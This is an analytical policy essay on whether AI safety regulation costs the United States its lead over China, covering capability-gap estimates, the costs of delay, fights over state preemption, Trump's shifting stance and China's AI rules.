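Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. The US government's testing center, CAISI, gets similar results. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, although DeepSeek's own results suggested two. CAISI's figure is more believable because it chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that aren't public. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. Its cyber skills matched those of an American model from February.

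Some measures make the race look much closer. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and the Bloomberg analyst found a gap of 3 percent on a benchmark called LiveBench in October. Small gaps are hard to interpret because once the best models get most of a test right, even a large advance adds only a few points. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, then found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

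By late November, Tom's Hardware was citing an Epoch estimate that put the American lead at six to seven months, and suggesting that it might grow to nine. All of these figures compare public models. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to the lead because American companies often hold their best models longer before releasing them.

### What delay costs

Alexander's 1 percent is supposed to include delay, but a percentage of training costs measures it poorly. The review in the American AI Security Act could last 60 days, almost a third of a lead of six to seven months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, or about 2.3 points in 60 days. That is less than the uncertainty about a single model's score. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2, for example, is about 149 to 157.

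Waiting for approval can be expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center three months late would cost its owner about $178 million, seven times what Alexander allows for a year of testing. A developer whose new model is awaiting approval would lose less on the same chips, because it could still use them to sell its previous model. But a government would probably cut the cost of its mandate more by hiring enough reviewers to prevent delays than by simplifying the tests.

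While a developer waits to release a new model, it can use the model internally to write code or help build the next one. It mainly loses revenue and experience with customers, and American developers can afford to lose some revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

An American delay may also slow Chinese developers down, because they train their models on the answers of better American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. IFP estimates that China's shortage of computing power should set it back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of them.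 The ChinaTalk article therefore argues that if American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new training material, and the balance between them might hardly change.

This argument depends on thin evidence about distillation, as the article admits. Some knowledge also spreads without a release, through gossip between researchers or when people change jobs, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions. The argument also gets weaker as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Anthropic says that its latest defenses have cut the harvested data by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. A Chinese developer that could no longer copy American models would fall further behind, but an American delay would then do less to slow it.

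In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the capabilities China builds with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. Only the second group would grow more slowly if American progress slowed.

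Limits on development set a company back more than late releases do, because they put it behind its own development schedule. By IFP's rate, an American company that gave up half its computing power would fall about three months behind. The ChinaTalk article concludes that restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

### Forbidden capabilities and slower adoption

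Some rules would prevent a developer from selling a capability at all. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public after announcing that the model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the government's response as a de facto system of pre-approval for frontier models. It also reports that a cofounder of Z.ai expected a Chinese model to match Mythos by the end of the year. If he was right, no Chinese competitor could serve the customers American developers turned away for about eight months.

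CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest how safeguards could lose American developers sales. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for a preview version of Mythos. But CAISI ran the American models without some of the safeguards that are on in their public versions. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. A security researcher with a legitimate request that an American model blocks might therefore choose the weaker Chinese one. The American developer would lose a customer but be no less capable, so a rule requiring such safeguards matters more for market share than for a race to build the most powerful system.

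Alexander worries more about rules for the people who use AI. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as he describes it, schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess every year whether it discriminates, and must let affected people appeal. Some might decide AI isn't worth the trouble. He thinks China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. If so, slow adoption would hurt the United States where its advantage in chips helps least. This is plausible, but the Colorado law deals with discrimination, so we can't infer much from it about the cost of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

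Safety rules could also speed up adoption. CNAS expects companies and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, and cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. These cautious buyers might adopt AI sooner if safety rules led them to trust it more. This argument is based on incentives, and sales figures from before and after a new rule would be much better evidence.

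### The pauses of 2026

The two leading American developers slowed their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as it reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The effect of these decisions is hard to estimate because outsiders can't see what the companies would have built in the meantime.

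Chinese developers did not obviously catch up. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese one 47. This doesn't prove that pauses are harmless, because the United States had also tightened its chip rules over the same period, American companies had made distillation harder, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, which lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

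Another security measure, Anthropic's defenses against distillation, might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. No law required Anthropic to accept this cost, and the defenses also help it stay ahead of the companies that copy its models. It might be less willing to spend as much on a measure that helped its competitors.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later made a similar argument about countries, writing that the pacing of AI in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have". Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes him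 in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

The change shows that a company fears losing ground if it pauses alone. It is weaker evidence against safety mandates, because Anthropic's competitors include other American companies. A law that made them all pause together would leave only the risk of losing ground to foreign companies, which American companies currently lead by several months.

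### Which companies a rule binds

A rule on developing AI applies only to companies that build it in the country, while a rule on selling AI applies to every company that sells it there, including foreign ones. If Washington required tests for every model on the American market, a Chinese developer would have to pass them or stay out, so the tests would not put American developers at a disadvantage at home.

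A large market's rules can even spread abroad, because a company may find it cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest standard than to make several versions. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, because many companies follow European Union rules worldwide. If the same happened with AI testing, a strict country's rules would raise foreign competitors' costs almost as much as those of domestic firms.

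This may work less well for AI than for cars. A developer can switch off a feature in one region or release a model there later, which is much easier than building a separate version of a car. Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, and there may be no seller for a regulator to stop. CAISI points out that users who host such a model themselves can also get around its safeguards. Rules on sale don't help American companies compete in third countries without such rules, and they don't apply to systems that a foreign government builds for its own army.

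How much domestic rules disadvantage a country's firms also depends on the rival's rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes a crackdown on Chinese technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, after which Beijing loosened its rules to help the economy. An American rule would have put American firms at less of a disadvantage during the crackdown than after it. American lawmakers can't count on Beijing's rules staying the same while a U.S. law is in force.

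### Cumulative burdens, close races and start-ups

The best case against safety mandates is that the costs of many rules could add up. Alexander considers a scenario in which his cost estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such rules. If each raised training costs by 10 percent on top of the last, the total would rise 2.6-fold, and a tenfold advantage in computing power would shrink to less than fourfold. At IFP's rate, that loss is worth about 4.5 months, or most of the current gap. This could happen without anyone intending it, because Congress, state legislatures and federal agencies can each add a requirement that looks inexpensive by itself, and none of them is responsible for the total.

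Alexander replies, correctly, that export controls matter more, but that doesn't make the burdens any smaller. A better reply is that nobody has proposed anything close to ten rules of this size, though that could change, particularly after an accident.

Delay could also matter more in the future than it has so far. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the developer with the best system will improve fastest, and a lead of a few weeks might grow into one that nobody can close. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a milder version, in which more computing power leads to better models, which bring in revenue and help build the next generation. A pre-release review would do limited damage to a developer's position in such a race because the developer could still use the model internally. A rule against internal use would do more damage because it would slow the research that extends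 the lead. But a dangerous system might also do harm during internal use, before any outsider had tested it.

Testing can be a proportionally larger expense for start-ups. Spending $25 million on it adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a $25 billion training run, but 10 percent to the cost of a $250 million one. A company that can't afford this may never become a competitor, and comparisons of existing models won't include it. The laws that Alexander examines avoid much of this problem by applying mainly to the biggest companies. But if the cost of training a powerful model keeps falling, a threshold that made sense when a legislature chose it could later cover much smaller firms.

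### Rules that could help a country lead

Some safety rules protect a country's lead in AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model without paying to train it. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights, which should make theft by a foreign government harder. Safety campaigners support chips that report their location because they would help verify a pause in AI development, and Alexander thinks these chips would also make smuggling easier to stop.

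These benefits have limits. SB 53 requires a report, and a developer with poor security could presumably still write one. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation needs only a model's answers, so even perfect protection for the weights would not prevent it. Location reporting might do more for the American lead, because computing power contributes so much to it, but only if the government acted on the reports. Alexander notes that the agency in charge of stopping smuggling has only about $50 million a year to do so.

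He adds that cheap rules now could prevent much harsher ones later. Governments tend to overreact to disasters, as he thinks they did with aviation after the September 11 attacks. If testing halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1 percent to training costs, it would probably be worthwhile even to someone who cared only about winning. However, nobody knows whether testing would come close to halving the risk.

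### From lost time to a chance of winning

In the worked example, q was the chance that a state wins when it alone is strict and the two states are otherwise equal. To estimate it, suppose that the first state to reach some level of AI wins, and that nobody can predict exactly how far apart the two will finish. If the difference between their finishing times follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ months, a state that loses d months has

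q = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Epoch's gap has moved between four and 14 months since 2023, so six months seems a reasonable σ for a race that ends soon. A longer race leaves more room for surprises, and 12 months may fit it better. Both values are assumptions.

| Burden on the strict state | Time lost | q if σ = 6 | q if σ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure at 2 percent of training costs | 3 days | 0.49 | 0.50 |
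| A 60-day review, if all progress stopped | 2 months | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Ten burdens of 10 percent each | 4.5 months | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| A six-month halt in development | 6 months | 0.16 | 0.31 |

For the testing and review rules now under discussion, q is probably between 0.4 and 0.5. The table's 0.37 is too low for a 60-day review, since developers keep working during the review and Chinese companies have to wait for new models to copy. In the worked example, a q between 0.4 and 0.5 made strictness the better choice whatever the rival did. A long halt by one country alone could easily put q below 0.3, where the example became a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival slowed by half as much, a six-month halt would set the country back only three months relative to the rival, and q would be between 0.31 and 0.40.

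These estimates could be badly wrong. If σ were only two months, a two-month loss would bring q down to 0.16. The formula also treats the two states as equals, although the United States is ahead. With a seven-month lead and a σ of six months, its chance of winning would be 88 percent, and losing two months would reduce that to 80 percent. An equal state would lose 13 points rather than 8, so a mandate would reduce the leader's chances less.

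Governments may not act on estimates like these. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be to slow down comfortably, and got no clear answer. Qian thinks that fear of losing matters more to these people than benchmarks do, and that arguments about China's electricity, data and talent sustain that fear even though China lacks chips.

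## How is the foreign rival used in domestic fights over AI rules?

Safety rules that delay American developers by a few days or weeks shouldn't cause much fear of losing to China, but the fear is useful to people who oppose the rules for other reasons. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article about the United States and China, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians have exploited this fear since 2022. He says companies want less oversight, politicians want a simple story, and both use the race to present what they want as patriotism.

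### The argument from the arms race

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". The belief assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

He finds this reasoning throughout American politics. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said America should beat China through innovation and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". When President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, the White House said the order's "onerous" requirements threatened American leadership. In March, OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could weaken national security, and Google asked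 for a federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models.

Democrats also talk about the race, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) calls belief in it a rare point of agreement between Trump and Joe Biden. But Democrats draw a different conclusion from it. In his farewell address, Biden said America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and he also asked for safeguards.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions, with mixed success. He disputes that leads last by pointing out that the gap between American and Chinese models on benchmarks shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. But the American lead has lasted when measured in time. Each model's advantage disappears quickly, but American companies keep releasing new models that restore the lead, and they could lose it if they slowed down enough. He also disputes that rules hurt competitiveness, writing that environmental standards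 "created Tesla and BYD", which goes too far. A review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. This finding is enough to support his argument, because a country gains little by giving up rules that barely affect its competitiveness.

His remaining objection is that deregulation makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, so a country that wins this way may be less safe. This is persuasive for accidents caused by a country's own systems but less so for misuse, because American testing rules wouldn't stop someone from using a Chinese open-weight model to build a weapon.

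Abiri's quotations show that people make the argument, but not that it changes policy. The worked example suggests how it could. Suppose the true value of q is 0.40, meaning a state that is strict while its rival is not wins 40 percent of the time, so each government should be strict whatever the other does. Opponents of a safety mandate could exaggerate how bad a Chinese victory would be or how much the mandate slows American companies.

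At least with these numbers, opponents of a mandate do better by convincing people that it causes delay than by exaggerating the danger of China. If a government comes to believe that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster (worth 0 instead of 20), it still gains 3 points by being strict when its rival is strict, and 1 point when its rival is lax. But if it comes to believe that q is 0.25, it expects to lose 3 or 9 points by being strict, depending on whether its rival is strict or lax, so it will be lax. This change in belief is enough to make it lax, even without campaign donations.

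In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, cited competition with China when he warned against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

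Trump usually claims a longer lead. In January 2026 he said that America was ahead "by a lot", though experts consulted by PolitiFact put the lead at a few months, and in November he said that China was a year behind. If he is right, America can adopt safety rules with less risk of losing the race. Under the earlier formula for the chance of winning, with a σ of six months, losing two months would lower a country's chance from 98 to 95 percent if it started with a 12-month lead, and from 84 to 75 percent if it started with a six-month lead.

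### Overriding the states

States have passed most of the binding American rules on advanced AI, so Washington's attempts to override them are a good test of how well appeals to foreign competition work. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China, as Abiri notes. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was going to fail. Even so, the warnings about China had not persuaded enough senators to keep it. California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December.

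Trump then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025 he had argued that overregulation would let China win and called for a single federal standard, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* reports. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president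 nor the commission has the power to override the states.

Pressure on individual states worked better. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements.

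These cases are weaker evidence for Abiri than they seem, because a lawsuit is expensive for a state whether or not its legislators worry about China, and Utah Republicans had reasons to avoid a fight with a Republican White House. Pressure also did not always work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, but he signed it. Fiefia later unseated a state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. He plans to bring his bill back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

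Companies would have reasons to oppose state laws even if China had no AI industry. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, complains that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information that could verify them. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That number is hard to take seriously, because $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. But a company that operates in 50 states has an interest in following one set of rules, and might have asked for the same federal law without mentioning China.

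### A bargain over federal rules

Because the industry wants something from Congress, supporters of safety rules can ask for something in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The deal resembles the linkage Putnam saw at Bonn, except that both sides were domestic.

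House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that the industry would use the freeze in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

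After the Democrats won the midterms, Trahan began to rewrite it. In the version she outlined on November 19, the federal rules would be a floor, so states could keep laws that protect people more. Lau and colleagues report that she also wants audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. With a floor, developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law, so the industry would get much less of what it wanted from the deal. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggests that Congress could instead match the strongest state protections, which would make further state laws less necessary.

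Sebastian Mallaby writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. He also thinks the race may depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on which builds the smartest model first. If so, a bill that covers only the biggest developers would do little harm to America's position, but conflicting state rules for ordinary users of AI could do more.

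### Do companies move, evade or capture their regulators?

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model more generally how companies respond to AI rules. A government decides whether to regulate, and if it does, companies comply or evade. The government can then tolerate the evasion or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad, and companies can respond by leaving the market. A country can end up with no rules, with compliance, with partial evasion, or without some of the companies. Companies are more likely to comply when evading costs more than complying, or when they expect evasion to provoke tougher rules.

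Governments also compete for AI companies and investment, which lets companies play them off against each other. The model allows four global outcomes. Countries may keep separate rules and tolerate some evasion, agree on common rules, end up following the rules of one large market, or diverge so far that companies need a different product for each country. Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented world in which governments insist on independence where it matters most to them and cooperate selectively. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the academic article behind the model, predicts that countries with similar interests may form clubs, but that the high stakes will push governments toward isolation.

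Companies may capture a regulator, getting it to serve their interests instead of the public's. Lancieri and colleagues see Trump's January 2025 order as a move toward industry's preferences that invited companies to relocate to the United States and made strict rules harder to sustain elsewhere. The European Union has since postponed some of the requirements in its own AI rules, which is consistent with their view but doesn't show that the order caused the delay.

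A model in which each country has one regulator fits the fights over American state laws less well. The examples of withdrawal that Lancieri and colleagues give come from abroad, such as Google and Meta leaving China over censorship. In the United States, companies mostly asked another part of the government to remove the rule. xAI sued Colorado, and Google and OpenAI turned to the federal government. A company that can get a law overturned doesn't have to comply, evade or leave, and the model leaves out this option.

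Capture is difficult to detect because a government that loosens a rule may have given in to companies or may sincerely believe that keeping the rule would mean losing the race. Chip exports help separate these explanations, since selling advanced chips to China is good for Nvidia and bad for the American lead. When Nvidia lobbied to sell its H200 there, a government that cared mainly about the race would probably have refused. However, the Trump administration may have allowed the sales to improve relations with Beijing or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

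In Congress, by contrast, the Republican speaker and the leader of the House Democrats both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill by the end of November 2026, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Here, rivalry with China is an argument for regulating an American company more strictly. Abiri concentrates on cases where rivalry weakens rules, so he misses how much its effect depends on what the rule does. Rivalry increases support for rules that keep something from China and reduces support for rules that slow American developers.

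Anthropic has used the race to argue for several policies. In its March 2025 submission to the government, quoted by Abiri, it asked for fewer barriers to deploying AI and warned that developers might have to move overseas if they couldn't get enough electricity. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly.

### When developers ask to slow down

Developers want more than weaker rules, since they have also asked for a slowdown. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress that pausing American development would "hand over its power" to adversaries. In September 2026 he called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination, and cooperation between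 countries. Anthropic promised to adopt the evaluators on its own, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

Trump responded the next day. He said he worried about giving up America's edge over China, and that winning the race would itself help deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The heads of leading developers were asking for restraint, while the president used China as a reason to refuse it. One would expect the opposite if the developers had captured him.

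The developers may still have been acting in their own interests. A slowdown that binds everyone would keep the leading companies in the lead. Testing rules cost them proportionally less than they cost start-ups, and a federal law might free them from state ones. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model only over an imminent catastrophe. The chief executives may also be afraid of what they are building. The burdens their companies are willing to accept are better evidence of their motives than their speeches are. Both companies committed unilaterally to only one of the three proposals, the evaluators, which is probably the least demanding.

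On September 29 Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and sets no consequences for breaking it, according to *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

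An agreement like this can help companies in an assurance game, because it gives them a common standard and some reason to expect competitors to follow it. It can't do much in a prisoner's dilemma. It also let Trump announce safeguards without asking Congress for a law, and let the companies show they were acting before a new Congress could decide what they should do.

### Trump before and after the midterms

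Trump's statements about AI rules have changed several times. In May 2026, while he was in Beijing, NPR's Deepa Shivaram noticed a shift away from the administration's general hostility to regulation (*How Trump may be changing his stance on AI regulation*, 2026), and the voluntary testing order followed in June. By September he was calling people who warn about AI "treasonous" and "traitors" (Walker, *Trump Claims the Only AI "Guardrail" Needed Is Himself*, 2026). In a call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said that critics were playing into the hands of people who "could also be China". This goes beyond the claim that rules are slow, because it makes support for them look disloyal.

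Trump wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

On November 6, three days after his party lost both chambers of Congress, Trump gave Ross Douthat an interview for CBS's *60 Minutes*. He said "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they didn't put America in "a deep second position" behind China, as quoted in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He also said he would definitely work with Democrats on AI safety, but only after Douthat raised the subject. When Douthat had asked earlier for one thing he would like to do with a Democratic majority, Trump chose immigration, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026).

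Trump also agreed that racing China makes AI worth the risk, and said that the Justice Department could manage that risk. As an example, he claimed that the department had told the head of a major AI company to "get ready to go to jail", after which the man changed everything (Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes the exchange at length). Nobody has confirmed the story or identified the man. If it is true, the government can restrain a developer without any AI law, but other developers can't learn from a private threat what they are allowed to do.

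In *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, a French commentary on the interview, Lautier argues that Trump accepts only guardrails that nobody has written yet, since he had spent a year attacking state AI laws. That is a fair criticism, and Trump lost nothing by being agreeable on television. Still, saying that safety rules are fine if America stays ahead is different from calling their supporters traitors. Supporters can respond to the first position with evidence about how much a particular rule costs and what China requires of its own developers. It is unclear whether Trump would listen, and his response to a finished version of the FRONTIER Act would reveal much more than the interview does.

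### Does China have a domestic level?

Trump told Douthat, "China has no guardrails, by the way," and Douthat replied that a totalitarian state is itself a guardrail. Trump agreed that whatever President Xi Jinping says goes, and said that his own power was "not quite that strong". China does have guardrails, and Trump's account of Xi's power leaves out the officials who write and negotiate the rules.

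China's main rules on generative AI date from 2023. In April of that year, the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft that would have required approval before any service could launch. It also required accurate model output, which no developer could guarantee. The final measures, issued in July, dropped both requirements but kept the rest, including algorithm filings, security assessments and a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

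The internet regulator released the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final version, including the planning commission and the ministries for industry and science. These bodies have to consider economic growth and technology as well as political control. Their signatures suggest that a stricter regulator had to compromise with them, which would count as ratification in Putnam's sense even though nobody voted. But the leadership could also have changed its mind and told everyone to sign. Abiri warns that Beijing's deliberations are closed, so scholars have to infer motives from public statements and changes between drafts.

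The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks competition explains much of this. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argues that China is strategically lenient toward its AI companies, which may give them a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She also warns that rules this permissive could lag behind the technology and lead to accidents. The 2023 revision supports her argument about leniency, as do the AI laws that Shenzhen and Shanghai passed in 2022, which mostly promote the industry. Local governments want successful companies for their tax revenue and jobs, so they have a reason to resist rules that would hurt those companies, although little is publicly known about how hard they try.

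Zhang's thesis also has to account for Beijing's harsher periods. In an earlier article, which Abiri cites, she argued that the crackdown on internet platforms was partly meant to push big companies toward core technologies such as AI. That may be right, but if both strictness and leniency count as serving the race, it is hard to say what evidence would count against her thesis. A useful test is whether Beijing ever imposes a rule that burdens its AI companies and gives the country no advantage over its rivals.

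China's rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, which took effect on July 15, 2026, may be an example. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customized humanlike agents rather than adapt them in time, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). In the terms of Lancieri and colleagues, two of China's largest technology companies are withdrawing products from their own market. But they can still train more capable models without offering these agents. Chinese rules seem strictest about what AI says to the public, which matters to the Party whether or not there is a race, and looser about how quickly developers build more powerful systems.

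That leaves little room for a slowdown. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also acknowledged the dangers, telling them to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Trump's account of Beijing's position suited him, but it is consistent with Xi's speech.

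Chinese officials have their own version of the arms-race argument. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. An official who believes this will probably see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to lock in America's lead, and export controls on chips make that suspicion reasonable.

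Each government's statements also strengthen opponents of restraint in the other country. Trump told Douthat that Xi is "all-in" on superintelligence and gave this as a reason America must have it. A Chinese official who wants fewer rules could quote Trump in the same way. Putnam calls the effect of foreign statements and pressure on domestic politics "reverberation." It helped the factions that wanted a deal at Bonn, but on AI it seems so far to have helped opponents of one.

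### Who can demand a rule and who can block one

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a binding rule | Congress, state legislatures, and agencies that already have legal authority | Party leaders, the internet regulator and the ministries |
| Who can block one | 41 senators, the president, the courts, and Congress in the case of state laws | Party leaders, and probably ministries that share responsibility |
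| What companies can do | Lobby, sue, fund campaigns or support a weaker federal law | Lobby officials privately or withdraw a product |
| What the public can do | Vote for candidates and, in some states, on the rules themselves | Complain, and hope that officials respond |

From January the Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to support a federal safety mandate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, including 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has only about two dozen members so far. They want to reduce AI's dangers "without sacrificing American leadership", in the words of Lau and colleagues, so a bill that appeared to help China would probably lose some of their votes too.

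The same obstacles protect the rules states have already passed. Opponents of California's law need a majority in Congress or a victory in court to remove it, and so far they have neither. So the argument about racing a foreign rival has done more to prevent a strong federal law than to repeal or overturn state laws.

In China, a few people can make or drop a rule quickly. A Chinese developer that objects to a national rule can't appeal to a rival party or expect a court to strike it down. Its best chance is to persuade a sympathetic ministry while the rule is still a draft.

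## Can a government trade its domestic rules for restraint abroad?

The obstacles that make an American safety law hard to pass could help an American negotiator. A treaty needs the votes of 67 senators, so a president can tell Beijing that the Senate would reject a weak one. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why a negotiator with less freedom to make concessions may get a better deal. But a government that wants to trade its AI rules for foreign restraint also has to make credible offers, and the same obstacles make that harder.

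### Why tied hands can help

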